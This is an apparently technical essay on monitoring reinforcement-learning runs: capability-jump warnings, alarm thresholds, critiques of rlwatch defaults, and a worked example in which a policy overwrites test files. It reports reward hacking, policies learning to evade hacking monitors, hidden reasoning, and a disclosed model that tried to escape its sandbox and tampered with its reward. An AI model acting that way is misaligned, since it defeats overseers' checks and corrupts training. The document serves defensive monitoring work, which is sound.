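The size of a jump is also a poor guide to how widely the new skill applies. After the bouncing-ball run, the policy solved 70–85% of new problems like those it had trained on, but fewer than 10% of the hard versions. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds of motion it had learned separately, and almost none that needed a different approach. A team that detects a jump should therefore test the model on related tasks before deciding what it can now do.

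### The case for capability warnings

If long-horizon ability appears in the middle of a run, the developers' safety tests and access limits may be out of date before the next scheduled evaluation. An early warning can help even if it isn't very accurate, because the first response can be to run more tests. If a test takes an hour and the plateau lasts more than a day, a team has time to check several false alarms.

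There is also evidence that models change internally before their behaviour does. Barez and colleagues describe studies of earlier stages of training, where the mechanisms for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before recall improved. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a number that tracks such a mechanism as it forms.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested how general this is by training six small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. The models learned from correct examples, not through RL. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

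One measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the model's activations effectively use. It fell early in training and then recovered. In every case with a hard task, it reached its lowest point before the model learned the task. The models learned easy tasks while RankMe was still falling, so its low point gave no advance warning. Of the other measures, some changed too late, some were too noisy, and one changed only along with the behaviour.

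The 100% rate is weak evidence that a fall in RankMe predicts new abilities. The fall happened within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, so anything the models learned later was bound to come after it. The smallest model showed the same fall but never learned the hardest multiplication problems.

Two of Billa's other results look more useful. A linear probe could often recover the correct answer from the model's activations before the model could produce it. The probability the model gave the correct answer also crossed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. An RL team could track that probability for a set of known solutions without special tools, but a policy may solve the task in a way that none of them use.

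The main objection to capability warnings is that researchers must first choose what each of these measures will look for. They usually derive a progress measure by finding the mechanism behind an ability in a finished model, then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. They can't do this for an ability that no model has yet. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, and call for tests that make predictions in advance.

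More general measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, track how a model's errors on pairs of examples rise and fall together over a window of training steps. If errors on many examples start to change together, the model may be learning something that affects all of them. They prove that a number computed from these changes gives early warning of one class of gradual transitions. The method doesn't require naming the ability in advance, but someone still has to choose the examples, and if none of them depends on the new ability, their errors won't change together when it forms.

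The objection applies most strongly to treating a lack of warning signs as reassurance. If a team watches 20 long tasks and sees no progress on any of them, it has learned only about those tasks and others that need the same skills. The objection is a much weaker reason not to watch such tasks at all, because developers can usually name the abilities that would change their safety precautions, such as finding and exploiting a software vulnerability without help, and can build shorter tasks and milestones for those abilities before the run starts.

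## Setting alarms and acting on them

It's worth deciding before a run starts which readings will count as an alarm and who will respond. Training software checks its signals thousands of times, so a rule that looks strict for one check can still go off every few hours. People who have to choose a response during an alarm will also be tempted to let an expensive run continue.

### Before the run

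The best baseline is a set of earlier clean runs with a similar recipe. Suppose a team has 20 such runs and records the most extreme value a signal reached in each. If the threshold is the second most extreme of those values, a new clean run has a 2 in 21 chance of crossing it, or about 10%. This holds however noisy the signal is, as long as the new run behaves like the old ones. With only five clean runs, setting the threshold at the most extreme value gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 6.

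A team with no earlier runs has to set its alarm thresholds from the opening steps of the current run. These steps are a poor guide to the rest of the run because the value model is still inaccurate and the reward often climbs fastest then, so the thresholds are best treated as provisional.

Detectors that flag single rollouts need a baseline too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) sets its detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. At that rate, a step with 256 honest rollouts produces about 13 false flags, so the alarm should depend on the share of rollouts flagged. That share has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a reading of 9% or more would be unusual.

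The team should also store every rollout with its prompt, reward and test output, so that anyone investigating an alarm can find the responses that moved an average. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier as *What Broke & Why*, recommends logging one line per episode with the separate parts of the reward, the agent's search queries, the number of tool calls and a label for the kind of failure. Storing the text of 1,000 steps of 256 rollouts, at 2,000 tokens each, takes only about 2 GB.

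One named person should have the authority to pause the run at any hour, preferably someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the run. Software can handle the actions that need no judgement, such as saving a checkpoint at every alarm and stopping the run when the loss becomes infinite or NaN.

### False alarms over a thousand steps

If a signal has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will give 10 false alarms on average over 1,000 steps, and five such signals will give 50. To keep the chance of any false alarm from the five signals to about 10% for the whole run, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.3. Even then, most alarms will be false if reward hacking occurs in few runs.

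The usual remedy is persistence, which requires the signal to stay past its threshold for several steps in a row. This works very well when noise is independent from step to step, but much less well when high readings tend to follow one another. The table compares independent steps with a case where a high reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another. In both cases the signal is past its threshold on 1% of steps.

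| High readings required in a row | False alarms per 1,000 steps, independent | False alarms per 1,000 steps, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.3 |

In the correlated case, the high readings come in a few long episodes, and most last long enough to trigger a rule that requires three high readings in a row. The rule would have to require 35 in a row to reduce false alarms to 0.001. On the invented hacking curve from earlier sections, the hacking rate grows from 7.6% to 31% during a 34-step wait after step 150.

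Successive steps are usually correlated because the policy changes only a little with each update. Smoothing adds more correlation because two neighbouring values of a 20-step moving average share 19 of their 20 steps, so requiring both to be high is barely stricter than requiring one. A quicker check is to sample a second batch of rollouts from the same checkpoint on different prompts. If the reading returns to normal, the first reading was probably due to chance.

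Requiring two signals to agree before raising an alarm is less useful when both can have the same cause. For example, a batch of unusually easy prompts can lower both entropy and reward spread, so a drop in both is weaker evidence of a problem than two independent signals would be.

### The thresholds in *What Broke & Why*

Verma claims 30 to 100 steps of warning, assuming that someone is watching entropy, the mean and spread of rewards, KL from the starting model, the gradient norm, and the share of responses with formatting errors. Verma suggests starting with thresholds of entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row and KL above about 0.5, and with the gradient norm capped at 1.0, but advises readers to measure their own runs before relying on these numbers.

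The chapter that makes the claim gives no lead times for individual runs, and some runs elsewhere in the book don't fit the claim. In one, the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix software bugs fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. If the fall was steady, entropy passed 0.10 around step 25, so a rule that waits ten steps would have gone off at about step 35, after the collapse. A later version of the run collapsed between steps 18 and 22, too early for 30 steps of warning.

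The guide also doesn't specify whether its KL threshold of half a nat is per token or per response. Half a nat per token adds up to 150 nats over a 300-token answer, which is very far from the starting model. But a policy needs more than half a nat per response to raise its pass rate on a prompt from 30% to 90%.

Two other parts of the book offer better evidence. In a series of failed runs with a search agent, the reward fell about 15 steps after the number of turns per episode jumped. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number of turns, and calls this a rule of thumb.

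The other is a run that clearly hacked its reward. The search agent earned points for correct answers and separate points for behaviour such as citing what it had retrieved and avoiding repeated searches, so it could earn the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at about step 1,302. Held-out accuracy gave about 300 steps of warning of the collapse, but by then the hacking was well under way. Held-out accuracy also isn't one of the five recommended panels. Verma lists an automatic alarm for this pattern as an open problem.

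The guide's most useful lesson is about when to stop a run. Verma killed one run at around step 50 because its entropy was low, then resumed it. Its validation score went from 0.59 at step 50 to 0.65 at step 70, which made it the best of its group on that measure. The guide now recommends combined conditions:

- Low entropy alone triggers a warning and a checkpoint.
- Low entropy with little reward spread and no held-out improvement stops the run.
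- A KL spike with a falling held-out score stops the run or rolls it back.
- A loss that is no longer finite stops the run immediately.

These rules are sensible, but the held-out condition is also noisy. By Verma's figures, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 16 points when measured on 36 questions and 4.4 points on 500. If the policy's true accuracy rises by two points between two checks, each on 500 fresh questions, the measured change will still be zero or negative about a quarter of the time.

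### What rlwatch's defaults assume

rlwatch is an open-source Python library that watches the metrics of PPO and GRPO runs and sends alerts by Slack, email or other channels. Its default rules, listed in rlwatch's *Detectors*, are a good example of how much a threshold depends on the run it was designed for.

| Signal | Default alarm | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | below 1.0 for 50 steps | Healthy runs stay above 1.0 |
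| KL | 3 standard deviations above the mean of the last 100 steps | Trouble arrives as a sudden spike |
| Reward variance | 3 times its early level | Rewards can vary much more than they did at the start |
| Reward distribution | a statistical test finds two clusters (p < 0.05) | Honest rewards form one cluster |
| Average reward | moves in one direction for 50 steps, by more than 0.1 in total | The curve is nearly free of noise |
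| Advantage spread | 3 times its recent level | The algorithm doesn't rescale advantages, as GRPO does |
| Gradient norm | 3 standard deviations above its early level | The early steps were typical |
| Loss | not a finite number | Nothing; this is always a failure |

Many reasoning models would fall below the entropy threshold from the start. Every final entropy that Jin and colleagues reported was below 1.0, including those of their best maths models. According to rlwatch's *Entropy collapse*, the detector ignores the first 20 steps, then sends a warning after 25 consecutive low readings and a critical alert after 50. A healthy run with an entropy of 0.4 would therefore get a critical alert around step 70. The same page advises lowering the threshold for such models, which requires knowing their normal entropy.

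The KL rule has the opposite problem. rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* warns that a rolling baseline follows slow drift. If KL rises by a constant amount g per step, the mean of the last 100 steps is about 50g below the current value and their standard deviation is about 29g. The current value is then only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so steady growth never triggers the alarm, however fast it is. The library can freeze the baseline instead, but KL also grows in healthy runs, and a frozen baseline would eventually trigger the alarm in most of them.

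The two reward rules in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* work better with learned reward models than with pass/fail tests. The variance of a pass/fail reward can't exceed 0.25, so if the early pass rate is between about 9% and 91%, the variance can't triple and set off the first alarm, even if the policy hacks the reward in every rollout. Pass/fail rewards also form two clusters, at 0 and 1, so the rule that checks for two clusters would flag almost any run with a reasonable mix of passes and failures.

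rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* acknowledges that a steadily rising reward could be hacking or learning and that the detector can't tell which. In practice the rule would rarely go off on raw data. With 256 pass/fail rollouts per step, chance alone moves the average by about 0.04 between steps, so even a policy that improves quickly will have a down step long before it reaches 50 in a row.

rlwatch limits repeated messages. The same detector stays silent for 100 steps at the same severity, and a run can send at most 50 alerts. This protects people from a flood of messages, but it doesn't make the individual alerts any more accurate, and false alarms could use up the limit before a real one.

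The published demonstrations are a synthetic log and a small GPT-2 run with a learning rate deliberately set 2,000 times higher than in the corrected run. Neither involves reward hacking. rlwatch's tutorial calls the absence of alerts in the corrected run a "no-false-positive guarantee", but one run is far too little evidence for a guarantee.

rlwatch's advice on responding to alarms is better founded than its thresholds. Its *Playbook* recommends reading the model's outputs first after a reward-hacking alarm. It also warns against simply lowering the learning rate, because the policy will still find the exploit, only more slowly.

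### From pattern to next check

Combinations of signals narrow down the cause better than single readings. The table lists common patterns, their likely causes, and the check that best tells those causes apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| EV falls while reward rises | A new behaviour has made prompts more alike, or the value model is out of date | Read passing rollouts on prompts that used to fail |
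| KL spikes while true quality falls | The policy has moved to responses that the reward model misjudges, or the sampler and trainer disagree | Compare the two sets of token probabilities, then read the rollouts with the highest KL |
| Entropy and reward spread both near zero | The policy has solved the task, collapsed, or adopted one exploit everywhere | Run a held-out test and read ten rollouts |
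| Reward rises while held-out score falls | Reward hacking, or a change in the evaluation | Rescore an old checkpoint with the current evaluation |
| Reward is flat and most groups have identical rewards | The prompts are too easy or too hard | Plot pass rates by prompt |
| Responses get longer while accuracy is flat | Padding, or a loss that favours long responses | Compare the reward of long and short correct answers |
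| First successes on a long task | A new skill, or an exploit | Read every success, then test fresh versions of the task |

### One run from first alarm to decision

This example combines the invented hacking curve with the two kinds of prompt from the explained-variance section. A team is training a policy on programming problems with PPO and plans to run 1,000 steps of 256 rollouts each. The policy passes 90% of the easy prompts and 10% of the hard ones, and explained variance is normally 0.64. Before the run, the team decided that it would investigate if the ten-step average of explained variance stayed below 0.55 for five steps while reward was rising.

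That happens at step 160, when the pass rate has risen from 50% to 56% and entropy and KL look normal. Nobody knows yet that 12% of the rollouts overwrite their tests.

The engineer on duty pauses the run and saves a full checkpoint, including the value model and the optimiser's internal state, because training can't resume properly without them. She also turns off the automatic deletion of old checkpoints. Ten more steps would have taken the hacking rate to 18%, so an hour's pause is worthwhile.

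Next she reads rollouts with high rewards, starting with hard prompts, where hacks are easier to find. Only 12% of all rollouts are hacks, but hacks make up 57% of the passing rollouts on hard prompts because honest successes are rare there. Of the 20 she reads, 11 replace the test file. If she had found a real new technique instead, she would have recorded a false alarm and resumed the run.

The team then runs a held-out verifier, a set of hidden tests in a clean copy of the environment, on stored rollouts and searches them for edited test files. Together, the two checks find no hacks at step 50, 2 at step 100, 19 at step 150 and 30 at step 160. The team can get these counts only because it kept the old rollouts.

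To check whether the exploit explains the rise in reward, the team starts two short branches from step 160 with the same prompts. One is unchanged, and the other restores the original test files before grading. Verma likewise recommends changing one thing at a time when relaunching a failed run. In the unchanged branch, hacking reaches 27% after 20 steps. In the branch with restored tests, the pass rate immediately drops to 44%, then recovers towards 50% as the policy stops overwriting the tests. The exploit therefore accounts for the whole gain. But a few rollouts in that branch now make the program exit before the tests finish, which the grader also counts as a pass.

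The team has three options:

- It could resume from step 160 with both loopholes closed, which loses no training. By then, though, the policy has received reward for about 650 hacks.
- It could roll back. The policy had received reward for about 34 hacks by step 100 and about 3 by step 50.
- It could stop, which would make sense if nobody could close the loopholes without making the task useless.

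Beigi and colleagues' results support rolling back, because a policy that has already learned to hack resumes hacking much faster if a loophole reappears. The team goes back to step 50, discarding 110 steps of training, and closes both loopholes. It keeps the alarms on because a third exploit may appear. Deng and colleagues describe finding hacks, blocking them and watching for new ones as common practice.

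The alarm came 37 steps after the hacking rate passed 2% and 40 steps before it would have reached half of all rollouts.

### When the alarm may be a new skill

The right response to a suspected jump in capability is to run the next evaluation early. Prime Intellect's training framework runs evaluations every 100 training steps by default. In the rough model from the previous section, success on a 50-step task could rise from 1% to 50% in about 100 training steps, so a fixed schedule might miss nearly all of the rise.

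The team should save the checkpoint and test it the same day, first on fresh versions of the task to rule out an exploit, then on related tasks and on the safety tests that the new ability affects. Until the results arrive, it makes sense to limit who can use the checkpoint. A false alarm uses only some evaluation compute, so the threshold can be much looser than for an alarm that pauses training. The team usually has no reason to roll back a skill the run was meant to teach, but a pause is reasonable if the tests show that the planned safeguards no longer suit the model.

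### Why a signal loses value as a penalty

If a team subtracts a hacking detector's score from the reward, the policy can learn to fool even a good detector, as it can with any evaluator that becomes part of the reward. The absence of an alarm then no longer shows that the hacking has stopped. Wong and colleagues found that policies trained against a monitor often learned to evade it, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

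Stopping or rolling back a run doesn't reward the policy for evasion in this way, but it still selects somewhat for runs that the alarm misses. Suppose half of all attempts hack, and an alarm has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. A team that restarts until an attempt raises no alarm will end up with a hacking run about 18% of the time. This is much better than 50%, but the alarm will have missed the hacking in all of those runs. This is another reason to keep one check purely for monitoring.

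The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of cheating. If the reward depends on a grader that sees this reasoning, training may teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that configuration errors exposed reasoning to such graders in a fraction of the company's runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar accident at OpenAI, where some graders could see recent models' reasoning during RL. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no evidence of serious damage to monitoring.

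### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a developer acting on such warnings. In February 2026 it discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments responsible. The signs Anthropic describes were all in the model's text, and its account doesn't mention entropy, KL or value model error.

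By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems including hackable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. This figure counts environments, so it doesn't show how often the models hacked. Anthropic gives no hacking rates, alarm thresholds or lead times.

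Anthropic reports that its automatic monitors sometimes correctly flagged a flawed environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training for longer. Better thresholds wouldn't have fixed this. Anthropic doesn't give a cause, but reviewers who see many false alarms may well get used to dismissing them. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

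Anthropic also tested what happens when nobody intervenes, by training a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is a strong reason to treat a hacking alarm as a sign of a possible safety problem as well as wasted compute.

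OpenAI has disclosed that in o3 and later models, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen became more common over parts of RL training. OpenAI notes that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring. A team could log how often it appears at each checkpoint and use that as a warning signal, as long as they keep the number out of the reward.
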